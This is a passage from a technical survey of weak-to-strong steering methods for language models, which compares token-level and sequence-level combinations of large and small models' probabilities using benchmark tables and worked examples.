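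B·t/s needn't have the same bias, because its weights can favor either long or short responses. A fair test of the correction would have to record the responses' length as well as their accuracy.

### Strict grammars

The clearest gains come from tasks whose output must obey formal rules. Loula and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters write SQL database queries, descriptions of molecules, and goals for a planning program. At each step, their program removed the tokens that the grammar did not allow and normalized over the rest. The local normalizer is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. It becomes small when, given the text so far, the grammar forbids the tokens the model had made most likely.

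They measured the effect of the correction separately from their other improvements, using 10 samples.

| Task | Model alone | With grammar, normalized at each token | With grammar and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, accuracy | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 |
| Molecules, drug-likeness score | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Planning goals, accuracy | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

The weights improved database queries more than the grammar had, but made no significant difference for planning goals. Loula and colleagues call the gains from weighting modest compared with other parts of their method, such as running unfinished code to look for errors. Once they had added such checks, the weights still improved the database queries but not the other two tasks. The researchers also suggest that the bias from normalizing at each token may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose written under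 constraints.

Their results link the weights to quality, which the test on tuned models did not do. They added up the weights of all queries with the same meaning and compared each total with whether the query was correct. The correlation was 0.81 for database queries, 0.22 for molecules and 0.14 for planning goals. Part of this comes from repetition, because a correct query often appears several times in a set of samples. Still, the weights improved the results for database queries, where the correlation was strongest.

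### Two prompts and several lines of reasoning

Chan and colleagues study products of language models, which are closer in form to B·t/s than a grammar is. In their example with the two prompts about a favorite physicist and a favorite author, they collected 200 completions and scored each in two ways, with the product of whole-string probabilities and with the product normalized at each token. They then used the same model, GPT-2, to compute the probability of each completion after "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, and the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero.

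The contrast is large, but the check is somewhat biased toward the whole-string scores because all 200 completions came from a search for high token-level scores. This selection narrows the range of token-level scores, which tends to weaken any correlation with them. The completions were also very short, and the check concerns probabilities, not the quality of answers.

Their main experiments did measure accuracy. They gave each instruction-tuned model, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two different prompts for the same task and multiplied the resulting predictions. They then varied the number of particles and measured the correlation between how closely the samples approximated the whole-string product and how often the answers were correct. For the product, the correlation was positive in all nine combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.03 to 0.31, and statistically significant in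 six. For a plain average of probabilities, it was close to zero, as expected, because sampling from an average is the same as choosing one of the prompts at random, so better sampling can't raise its accuracy.

Direct comparisons with the token-level product are less encouraging. On a task that asks for an alphabetical list of words, sequential Monte Carlo raised Phi-4's accuracy from 26.2% (±1.6 points) to 28.5% (±1.1 points). An earlier version of the paper compares the two methods in more settings.

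| Model and task | Normalized at each token | Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, word sorting | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 27.6 ± 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word sorting | 43.2 ± 6.0 | 40.9 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, database queries | 49.4 ± 2.9 | 50.9 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 43.6 ± 3.4 | 41.7 ± 1.7 |
| Phi-4, JSON | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 86.4 ± 1.0 |

Three of the five differences favor the token-level product, and all five are within the margins of error. If the correction helps here, it helps by a point or two, too little to explain shortfalls as large as those steering showed on mathematics problems.

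Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) also deliberately leave out the correction in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. In their method, a model works through a problem several times, then generates a single answer from tokens that are likely after all of these lines of reasoning. The exact next-token rule they derive for their target contains a sum over all the ways of completing the answer after each candidate token. This sum has the same role as the look-ahead term, but their main algorithm treats it as equal for every candidate, so it cancels. They describe importance weights only as an optional addition.

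Arzhantsev and colleagues found that the uncorrected rule did better than power sampling on mathematics and programming problems, using Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and ran up to 38 times faster. Power sampling favors complete outputs to which the model already gives high probability, and one version of it corrects at the level of whole sequences. Because the two methods aim at different distributions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalizing at each token. It does show that a token-level rule aimed at a useful target can beat a more careful approximation of a less useful one.

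### Why the correction helps in some settings

A grammar can make the weights very uneven in a single step. If the model gives 1% of its probability to the allowed tokens, the weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. Tuning usually shifts probabilities less at each step. If the divergences that Hamidieh and colleagues measured came evenly from all 96 tokens, the logarithm of each normalizer would have varied by about 0.11 to 0.24 from one response to another. But over a whole response, these variations reduced the effective sample size to between a half and a tenth of the actual number of samples, so the small shifts alone don't explain why the reward stayed the same.

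The larger difference is in what a high weight indicates. With a grammar, it indicates that the rules allowed what the model was already likely to write, and a query written that way is more likely to be right. With two prompts for one task, it indicates that both prompts support the same answer, which is some evidence that the answer is correct. When the experts are models trained for formality and for a varied vocabulary, their agreement is little evidence of how formal or varied the text is.

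Emulated fine-tuning could resemble either case. Its weights are larger for responses in which tuning and scale favor the same tokens. When tuning encourages stating a specific fact, and the large base model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small one does, as with Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the weights would favor true statements. But they would rise just as much for a stock phrase that tuning encourages and that happens to be more probable under the large model. Whether factual answers would improve depends on which is more common, and the existing experiments don't measure that.

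Testing this directly looks feasible for short answers. If the divergence measured in the test on tuned models grew in proportion to length, it would be about 2 to 8.5 nats for a 300-token response, and each prompt would need from under ten to about 5,000 samples. Trivia questions would take the least compute to test, but steering already nearly matches direct tuning there. Grade-school mathematics would be more informative, since its solutions are fairly short and steering with a 7B pair recovered only about half of the 70B model's gain over the small one.

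## Applying the same log-ratio to passages and whole responses

Two methods from 2024 use the small pair's log-ratio without the token-level rule. In weak-to-strong search, Zhou and colleagues use the log-ratio to choose between passages that the large model writes unaided. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) train the large model until its own log-ratio over whole responses matches the small pair's. If the token-level rule limits steering, both methods should produce better answers than token-by-token steering does with the same small models, though this is an indirect test.

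### How weak-to-strong search works

The search leaves the large model's next-token probabilities alone. A program keeps several unfinished responses and repeats three steps:

1. The large model continues each unfinished response several times, adding a short chunk of text each time.
2. The two small models compute log t − log s for every resulting text, summed from the first token of the response.
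3. The program keeps the texts with the highest sums and discards the rest.

When all the remaining responses are complete, the program returns the one with the highest log-ratio. In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept four responses and continued each in four ways, so the program compared 16 texts after each chunk of five tokens. If a chunk is long enough to hold a whole response and the program keeps only one response, the search becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the large model writes N complete responses and the program picks the one with the highest log-ratio.

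The large model's probabilities do not appear in the score. They matter only because texts with low probability under the large model rarely become candidates. The program passes text between the models instead of adding up their scores for each token, so the models can have different vocabularies, and the large one can be a commercial model whose probabilities are private.

This search would become a version of sequential Monte Carlo if the program drew the survivors at random, in proportion to the t/s ratio of their newest chunk. When the large base model writes the candidates, a candidate's importance weight for the sequence-level distribution is t/s, so the output would approach that distribution as the number of candidates grew. Keeping the highest-scoring candidates instead pushes the output further toward responses with high t/s ratios.

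The example with colors and shapes shows how longer chunks supply some of the look-ahead that the token-level rule lacks. Suppose the program compares 16 candidates at each step and keeps one. With chunks of one token, "red" and "blue" have the same log-ratio, so the program starts with "red" half the time. It returns "red circle" in 50% of cases and "blue square" in about 41%. With chunks of two tokens, it scores the color and shape together and returns "red circle" in 90% of cases. For comparison, the sequence-level distribution starts with "red" 82% of the time, and the token-level rule does so 50% of the time.

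### Search compared with emulated fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues first tested the search on two tasks, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. The small models were 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2. The "untuned" one had already received supervised training on the task, so the log-ratio covered only the later training on preferences. A separate reward model for each task supplied the preferences and scored the results. For emulated fine-tuning, they tried five strengths, from a quarter to four times the log-ratio, and reported the best. Emulated fine-tuning could steer only the larger GPT-2 models, which share the small pair's vocabulary, while the search could also steer Llama models.

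On summaries, the search beat both emulated fine-tuning and best-of-16 sampling by wide margins and came close to direct tuning. On movie reviews, emulated fine-tuning beat the search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment needs only small edits to single tokens, such as "love" in place of "hate", while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. Their other tests fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per step, reviews were best when the search kept a single text and used short chunks, while summaries were best with eight texts kept and with medium-length chunks.

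That is roughly the pattern to expect if the token-level rule commits too early. Another possible explanation is that the movie-review task benefits from strong steering in one direction. The best strength for emulated fine-tuning on that task was 4, the highest that Zhou and colleagues tried. On summaries, it was one half for the smaller GPT-2 model and 1 for the larger.

The more demanding test used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. Zhou and colleagues used two released pairs of 7B models, one from Zephyr and one from Tulu 2. Each pair consists of a model before and after preference training. The win rates below are percentages, corrected for response length.

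| Large model | Small pair | Unsteered | Emulated fine-tuning, best strength | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Zephyr | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Tulu 2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Zephyr | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Tulu 2 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Zephyr | 34.4 | different vocabulary | 36.6 | 37.9 |
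| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Tulu 2 | 34.4 | different vocabulary | 36.0 | 39.1 |

The tuned Zephyr and Tulu 2 models won only 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons, yet the search used them to improve a model that already won 34.4%. The search also raised GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to about 20% with either pair. Emulated fine-tuning barely changed the Llama 2 models' scores and sometimes lowered them. The standard error of a score near 16% is up to about 1.3 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the search scored highest in every row.

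Zhou and colleagues also scored the responses with two reward models, and the ranking changed in one case. When Tulu 2 steered Llama-2-70B-chat, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search on both reward models, scoring 2.37 against 2.30 on one and −5.38 against −5.44 on the other.

The comparison is also uneven because the search selects the candidate with the highest log-ratio out of 4 or 16 at each step, while emulated fine-tuning samples a single response. Selection can raise a score even if the token-level rule is not flawed, and it makes the large model write 4 to 16 times as much text. Best-of-N sampling is a partial control, because it selects by the same log-ratio from the same number of candidates but waits until the responses are complete. The search beat it by 0.5 to 3.1 points in the table, which is a fair measure of the benefit of selecting early. Zhou and colleagues did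 not try generating 16 responses with emulated fine-tuning and keeping the one with the highest log-ratio, which would isolate the effect of the token-level rule.

The large models in the AlpacaEval comparison had already had chat training, and Zhou and colleagues did not tune them further the way the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had tuned the small ones. The scores therefore show that the log-ratio can improve a chat model, but not how closely the search imitates direct tuning.

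### Training a model to match the log-ratio

Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization changes the large model's parameters. Let M be the model in training, which starts as a copy of B, and let |y| be the number of tokens in a response. Zhu and colleagues minimize the average, over a set of prompts and responses, of

(1/|y|) · ( γ · log [ M(y | x) / B(y | x) ] − log [ t(y | x) / s(y | x) ] )².

The loss is zero when M's log-ratio for each response is 1/γ times the small pair's. Setting γ to 1 trains M to match the small pair's shift, and setting it to 0.1 trains M toward ten times that shift. The method needs only one response per prompt, and nobody has to label it as good or bad.

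The theory asks for something slightly different. With strength 1/γ, the sequence-level distribution is B·(t/s)^(1/γ) divided by its sum over all responses, C(x). Its log-ratio therefore satisfies

γ · log [ M(y | x) / B(y | x) ] = log [ t(y | x) / s(y | x) ] − γ · log C(x).

The loss leaves out the last term. Zhu and colleagues argue that C(x) will be close to one because M must remain a valid probability distribution. But C(x) depends only on γ and the three fixed models, so training M cannot change it. If B and s are the same model, C(x) equals one when γ is 1, and when γ is below 1 it exceeds one wherever tuning had any effect.

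In the color example, C(x) is 1 at γ = 1 and 1.64 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the loss sets M's target probability for "red circle" at 1.46, which is impossible. At γ = 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, C(x) would be about 180.

With real responses, the conflict is harder to notice. Any one long response has a tiny probability, so M can satisfy the loss on a training response by taking probability from responses outside the training data. The loss doesn't determine how M ranks those responses, and it doesn't favor the sequence-level distribution over the token-level rule in general. For a given response, the sequence-level distribution has a loss of (γ · log C(x))²/|y|. The token-level rule's loss at the same strength replaces C(x) with the product of local normalizers, and either loss can be smaller. The preference data that Zhu and colleagues used contained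 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and comparing the two responses would cancel C(x), but their loss treats each response separately.

### Large gains from a small pair

Despite this flaw, the method raised scores substantially. The table shows win rates in percent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, as judged by GPT-4o mini. Direct tuning used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, were tuned the same way.

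| Large model | Small model before and after DPO | Large model before | Large model after DPO | Large model trained on the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B with supervised training | 0.9 → 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 2.4 → 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.6 → 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

In the last row, the small Llama model's log-ratio raised the large model's score by 9 points, even though tuning had lowered the small model's own score. A small model may learn which responses are better without being able to write them. The Qwen2-7B-Instruct model's factual knowledge changed little. Its MMLU accuracy went from 69.9% to 69.4%, while its multiple-choice TruthfulQA score rose from 41% to 47%.

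Strength explains part of the advantage over DPO. In one test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the small pair with the 7B model before and after its own DPO training, and used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. At γ = 1, the score was 10.9%, close to the DPO model's 11.2%, as expected. At γ = 0.1, it rose to 15.3%. The 1.5B pair reached 27.7% with the same judge and γ, so something besides strength made the small pair's log-ratio more useful than the 7B model's own. Zhu and colleagues do not have an explanation for this. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a related method, with larger gains when a 7B model supervised another 7B model than when a 1.5B model did.

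The training data also contributed. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the rejected responses from the preference data, Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 40.3% under the second judge. Training on the preferred responses raised it to 45.2%. The DPO baseline was weak, since it did not improve Qwen2-7B-Instruct at any of six settings.

In a smaller experiment, the closest to emulated fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues took the log-ratio between the 1.5B base model and its fully tuned Instruct version and applied it to the 7B base model. The Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%, while the official 7B Instruct model scored 39.7%. They conclude that supervised training supplies knowledge that the log-ratio alone does not. Proxy-tuning had closed most of the corresponding gap on AlpacaFarm, but with different models and an easier test.

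Zhu and colleagues cite emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, but they compare their method only with ways of training the large model directly. Their results show that the log-ratio from a pair of small models can be very useful at high strength, but not whether matching that log-ratio over whole responses works better than applying it token by token.

### Later methods return to single tokens

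Zhou and colleagues also tried the GPT-2 log-ratio as a reward for reinforcement learning on movie reviews. For the larger models, giving the reward every few tokens worked better than giving the same total at the end of the response. Two methods from July 2026 build on this idea with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own responses and other models evaluate each token.

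*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the token-level rule as the teacher. The large model writes a response and is trained at each position to reduce its KL divergence from the rule's next-token probabilities. The sum of these divergences, averaged over the model's responses, equals the KL divergence between the model's and the rule's distributions over whole responses. A perfectly trained model would therefore sample exactly as the rule does, without the small models.

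Qwen3-8B was trained using a pair of 4B models, one of which had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The scores are average accuracies in percent over four competition-mathematics benchmarks and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before tuning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Small tuned model | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Large model before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
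| Large model trained to imitate the small tuned model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Large model trained to imitate the token-level rule | 51.8 | 60.9 |

In mathematics, the large model overtook the small tuned model, but it failed to do so when it only imitated that model. So the token-level rule can be a good target even for long solutions. The comparison doesn't include scores for generating text with the rule directly or for an 8B model after its own reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much of the usual shortfall remains.

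Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start from the whole-response theory, and their ideal objective leads to the sequence-level distribution. But in practice they credit each token only with its own log-ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens. If the KL penalty is also applied to each token separately, this is the one-token problem that the token-level rule solves.

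The small pair was a 1.5B reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%. The pair's log-ratio raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%, R1-Distill-7B from 56.7% to 63.1% and Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6%. Training R1-Distill-7B to imitate the small tuned model lowered its accuracy to about 50%.

In a separate comparison, training the 1.5B model and transferring its log-ratio worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B model for the same number of steps. It also used less compute. On the same 32 processors, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 for the large one, and the transfer added 4 hours on 8 processors. When compute is limited, a small pair of models and a token-level objective can beat direct tuning.

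Training on longer responses did not improve the transfer. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on two years of AIME problems after training on about the first 2,000 tokens of each response, but 45.6% after training on about 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a response, the large model's text is unlike what the small models would write, so the small models' log-ratio becomes large but unreliable. If so, sampling exactly from the sequence-level distribution could give worse results on long problems, because the probabilities of early tokens would also depend on these unreliable late ratios.

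### Training toward a whole-response target

Other work has found that a whole-response target does matter when the reward is not the log-ratio between two small models. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) raises a model's probability for each complete answer to a power above one and normalizes once over all answers. The token-level counterpart is lowering the temperature, which applies the same power to each token's probability and normalizes at every step.

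One method trains a model toward the whole-response version. It samples 16 candidate answers from the model at low temperature, uses a fixed copy of the original model to compute weights that correct for normalizing at each token, and trains the model to favor the answers with large weights. On a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, this training added 4.4 points on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, while lowering the temperature did not improve the score. The training objective also includes a term that pulls the model toward the low-temperature version, so the gain may not come entirely from the whole-response target.

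The same procedure could target B·t/s. The large model would write candidates, the small pair would help weight them, and training would build the correction into the large model's parameters. Training a second copy on the same prompts to imitate the token-level rule would then allow a comparison at equal strength, with equal data and one response per question. Search and preference optimization lack such a comparison.

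## How much of the shortfall comes from the small models

When an answer is a single token, token-by-token steering and reweighting whole responses give the same distribution, so the approximation gap is zero. Any difference from the directly tuned model is a transfer gap, which means the small pair's log-ratio differs from the change that tuning would have made to the large model. On such questions, steering often scores 4 to 9 points below the directly tuned model. Training the small model differently has removed 41% to 91% of that shortfall without changing how the program samples.

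### Answers of a single token

Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 and recent news used one-token answers but had no directly tuned model for comparison. The small model gained 8.8 points and GPT-3.5 only 2.3, although the researchers had retrieved the training articles specifically for the test questions.

On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the directly tuned 70B model was 9 points more accurate than the steered one. The prompt ends with "The answer is:" and only the letter that follows is scored, so the scored response is in effect one token. The control is not quite perfect, because a model could keep writing after the letter, and weighting whole responses would take that later text into account. This should make little difference if the model only restates the option it chose.

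The effect of the small pair is clearest when nothing else changes. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B with two pairs, one from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and one from Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 13B base model | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| 1.1B tuned model alone | 37.3 | 29.0 |
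| 13B steered by the 1.1B pair | 39.9 | 31.5 |
| 7B tuned model alone | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| 13B steered by the 7B pair | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| 13B directly tuned | 57.9 | 61.9 |

Steering with the 7B pair came within 2 points of direct tuning. With the 1.1B pair, the large model scored 11 to 15 points lower than it did without steering. In all four cases, the steered model scored within 3 points of the small tuned model, probably because tuning makes the small model put most of its probability on one answer. If it gives one letter a probability of 0.97, the scale shift must favor another letter by a factor of more than 30 to change the answer.

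These tests show that a transfer gap alone can produce a large shortfall. They can't measure the approximation gap on long answers, because a one-token answer has no earlier tokens that could commit the model to a bad continuation. The transfer gap may also be different on long answers, since writing a long solution requires skills that choosing a letter does not.

### Code

Of the skills Liu and colleagues tested, programming gained the least from combining a small tuned model with a large base model. The small tuned model for programming was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on code in general and then on Python. Liu and colleagues tested programming with CodexEval, which has 164 problems that each require writing a Python function to match a description, and with 200 data-science problems from DS-1000. The scores are the percentage of problems that a model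 solves at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base model | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B steered | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base model | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B steered | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Three of the four steered scores are lower than the 7B code model's. The fourth is higher, at 70.7 against 68.9, but the difference is within the margin of error because each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points on 164 problems. That steered score is also 18.5 points below the 70B code model's, a gap larger than the margin of error.

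Some programming skill did transfer. The first CodexEval problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The 13B base model's code compared only neighboring numbers, while the steered model's code correctly compared every pair.

Liu and colleagues attribute the results to the scale shift, which comes from general pretraining, but the larger code models show that scale does help when the large model itself trains on code. Tuning on code adds knowledge as well as changing how a model answers, and a 70B model can learn more from the same material than a 7B one. The scale shift comes from two models that both lack this training, so where a program depends on something that only the code model has learned well, the ratio of their probabilities may be little better than a guess.

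If the token-level rule were the main cause of the shortfall, it would have to cancel nearly all the benefit of a base model ten times as large.

### Noise at unlikely tokens

A small base model can also do harm by estimating the probabilities of rare tokens badly. The table gives the full results of the filter Mitchell and colleagues applied to the ratio B/s. In the table, p is the total probability of the tokens whose ratio the filter leaves unchanged.

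| Filter (p) | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

They describe the improvements as mild. But the error rate doesn't change steadily as the filter gets stricter, and the results have no error bars. If the test used 256 prompts, as their main comparison did, and errors occurred independently, the difference between two of these error rates would have a standard error of about 0.05. No filter changed the rate by much more than that. The experiment makes a very large effect of noise unlikely, but it can't distinguish a small benefit of filtering from a small harm.

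Steering is most useful when the large model has learned a fact to which the small tuned model assigns low probability. A strict filter removes noise, but it also stops the scale shift from raising the tokens for that fact.

Setting the ratio to 1 can also change a token's probability. In the unfiltered rule, a token keeps the probability that the small tuned model gave it only when its ratio equals the normalizer Z(h), which can be far from 1. In the example with colors and shapes, the small tuned model gives "circle" a probability of 0.1 after "blue", and the token-level rule raises it to 0.5. With p at 0.8, the filter keeps the ratio of 0.2 for "square" and sets the ratio for "circle" to 1. The products are 0.18 for "square" and 0.10 for "circle", so after normalizing, "circle" still has a probability of 0.36. A filter that replaced the ratios of unlikely tokens with the average ratio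 of the likely ones would be a better test.

### Where steering relies most on the small pair

In arithmetic word problems, steering raised the chosen token's probability more than twice as much on the left-hand side of equations as on the right. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that steering changes reasoning more than facts.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that a 13B base model probably already gives "13" a high probability after "16 − 3 =", which leaves little room for an increase. Subtraction is also a poor test of knowledge about the world, so the measurement provides little evidence about whether steering changes other kinds of facts.

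Steering seems to rely most on the small pair when the model has to choose a step, which is hard for a 7B model. The first problem in the GSM test set is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The 13B model, steered by a pair tuned on GSM, correctly subtracted the three eggs. It then multiplied the four eggs by seven, although the problem is about a single day, and ended with $30 instead of $18. It calculated the product, 28, correctly, but the multiplication was the wrong step. One example proves little, but this is the kind of mistake to expect if the small pair's judgment about steps limits the result.

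### Why more steering gives more truthful answers

With the same pair of small models, the large model loses 9 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA but writes more truthful answers than the directly tuned model. The effect of steering strength helps to explain this, because truthfulness kept rising up to twice the normal strength, even after informativeness had begun to fall. Liu and colleagues attribute that fall to the model declining to answer more often.

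At the normal strength of 1, then, the log-ratio had not yet had its full effect on truthfulness. A steered model can score higher than the directly tuned one on this measure if tuning shifted the small model toward caution more than it shifted the large one. This is consistent with the 7B chat model scoring slightly higher than the 70B chat model, and with the message given to the chat models, which told them to explain why a question makes no sense instead of giving an incorrect answer.

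On this account, the surplus in truthfulness is also a transfer gap, one that raises the score only on tests that reward caution.

Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages knowledge and steering preserves it. The strength test can't rule this out, because the large model's parameters stay the same at every strength. But if preserved knowledge were the main reason, the advantage should also appear when the model picks an answer from a list.

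### Training the small model for its actual use

Consistent proxy tuning, the method that He and colleagues proposed, leaves the token-level rule alone and includes the two untuned models in the small model's training. The loss for each correct token v is

−log softmax [ ℓ_t(v | h) + α · ( ℓ_B(v | h) − ℓ_s(v | h) ) ].

Training updates only t and leaves the two untuned models fixed. With α at 1, the softmax is the token-level rule. Training with α at 0 and then generating with α at 1 gives ordinary proxy-tuning.

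In ordinary training, each update raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − t(v | h), so the updates shrink as the small model becomes accurate. With this loss, the updates are proportional to 1 − P_tok(v | h), so they shrink only when the three models combined are accurate.

A yes-or-no question shows why this can matter. Suppose the correct answer is "no". The small base model answers "no" to almost everything and gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. Tuning corrects this bias by raising "yes" to 0.3. The large base model never had the bias and also gives "yes" 0.3. For "yes", B·t/s is 0.3 · 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.9, and for "no" it is 0.7 · 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.54. After normalization, the steered model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, although the small tuned model and the large base model both favor "no", because it applies a correction for a bias the large model doesn't have. Under the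 new loss, training would continue until the combination favored "no". To give "no" a combined probability of 0.9, the small model would have to give it 0.97.

For responses of several tokens, the per-token losses add up to −log P_tok(y | x), including the local normalizers. Training therefore directly maximizes the probability of good responses under the token-level rule. One could still compute B·t/s over whole responses, but it would no longer be the target, because t was trained with normalization at every step. Any remaining shortfall must have another cause, such as the small model's limited capacity.

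He and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to steer Llama-2-13B on six tasks. They tuned the small model with low-rank adaptation and compared the results with those of a 13B model tuned the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Small tuned model | Proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | Directly tuned 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 47.2 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 66.2 |
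| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 81.9 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 81.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 69.0 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| AG-News (topic of an article) | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 70.6 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 76.5 |

The five tasks other than TriviaQA are answered with a letter or with yes or no. On these, ordinary proxy-tuning averaged 6.1 points below direct tuning and slightly below the small tuned model alone. Changing the training recovered 2.6 of those points. The largest gain, on ARC-challenge, was measured on only 299 test questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

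He and colleagues also tested the method without text generation, on CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with short descriptions. They used a version with a small image network to steer one with a larger network on eight datasets. The directly tuned large model averaged 84.6% accuracy, ordinary proxy-tuning 77.2% and consistent proxy tuning 78.4%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, direct tuning reached 95.4%, but the two steered versions scored 77.0% and 77.5%, not far above the small tuned model's 74.8%. Here the small model seems to lack something that no change to the loss can supply.

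He and colleagues also varied α separately in training and in use. On ARC-challenge, accuracy was 55.9% when α was 1 in both, 32.1% when they trained with 0.2 and used 2, and 39.5% when they trained with 2 and used 0.2. This supports their view that a mismatch between training and use harms the result, although the mismatch in ordinary proxy-tuning differs from these extremes.

### Fewer queries to the large model

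Consistent proxy tuning is less convenient than proxy-tuning because it requires training a new small model for each large one, and the training needs the large model's logits for every example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, estimate most of those logits instead. They query the large model on a small, varied sample of the training data and fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the logits for other examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Where the uncertainty is high, the method queries the large model.

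Xie and colleagues tested four pairs of models on 11 tasks whose answers are all labels or options. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of proxy-tuning's shortfall that consistent proxy tuning removed.

| Small and large model | Large base model | Small model, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | Large model, fully tuned | Shortfall removed |
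|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, versions 0.1 and 0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 57% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 | 80% |

Using the estimated logits took less than 2% of the queries and gave averages within half a point of those for consistent proxy tuning in every row.

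Ordinary proxy-tuning did worse than the fully tuned small model in all four rows. With Qwen3, it did slightly worse than even the untuned large model. The scale shift may explain part of this. Before tuning, the 14B Qwen3 model averaged 84.9% on these tasks and the 8B model 85.6%, so the difference between them was a poor guide to the right answer. The two Mistral models are the same size, so that row tests a change of version, not scale.

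Consistent proxy tuning beat the fully tuned small model by at most 2 points, and with Mistral it did slightly worse. Much of its gain over proxy-tuning therefore seems to come from preventing harm caused by the scale shift, and only a little from using information from the large model.

The experiments with very few queries support the same conclusion. On CoLA, Xie and colleagues queried Llama-2-13B on about eight of 8,551 training examples and reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for consistent proxy tuning and 84.1% for proxy-tuning. They report that accuracy held up even with two examples, when the Gaussian process was close to a simple linear function. So few examples can't show which individual questions the large model gets wrong, though they might show an overall preference for one label, like the small model's bias toward "no" in the example above. Correcting such a preference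 may be most of what these tasks require.

### Training through the rule on longer text

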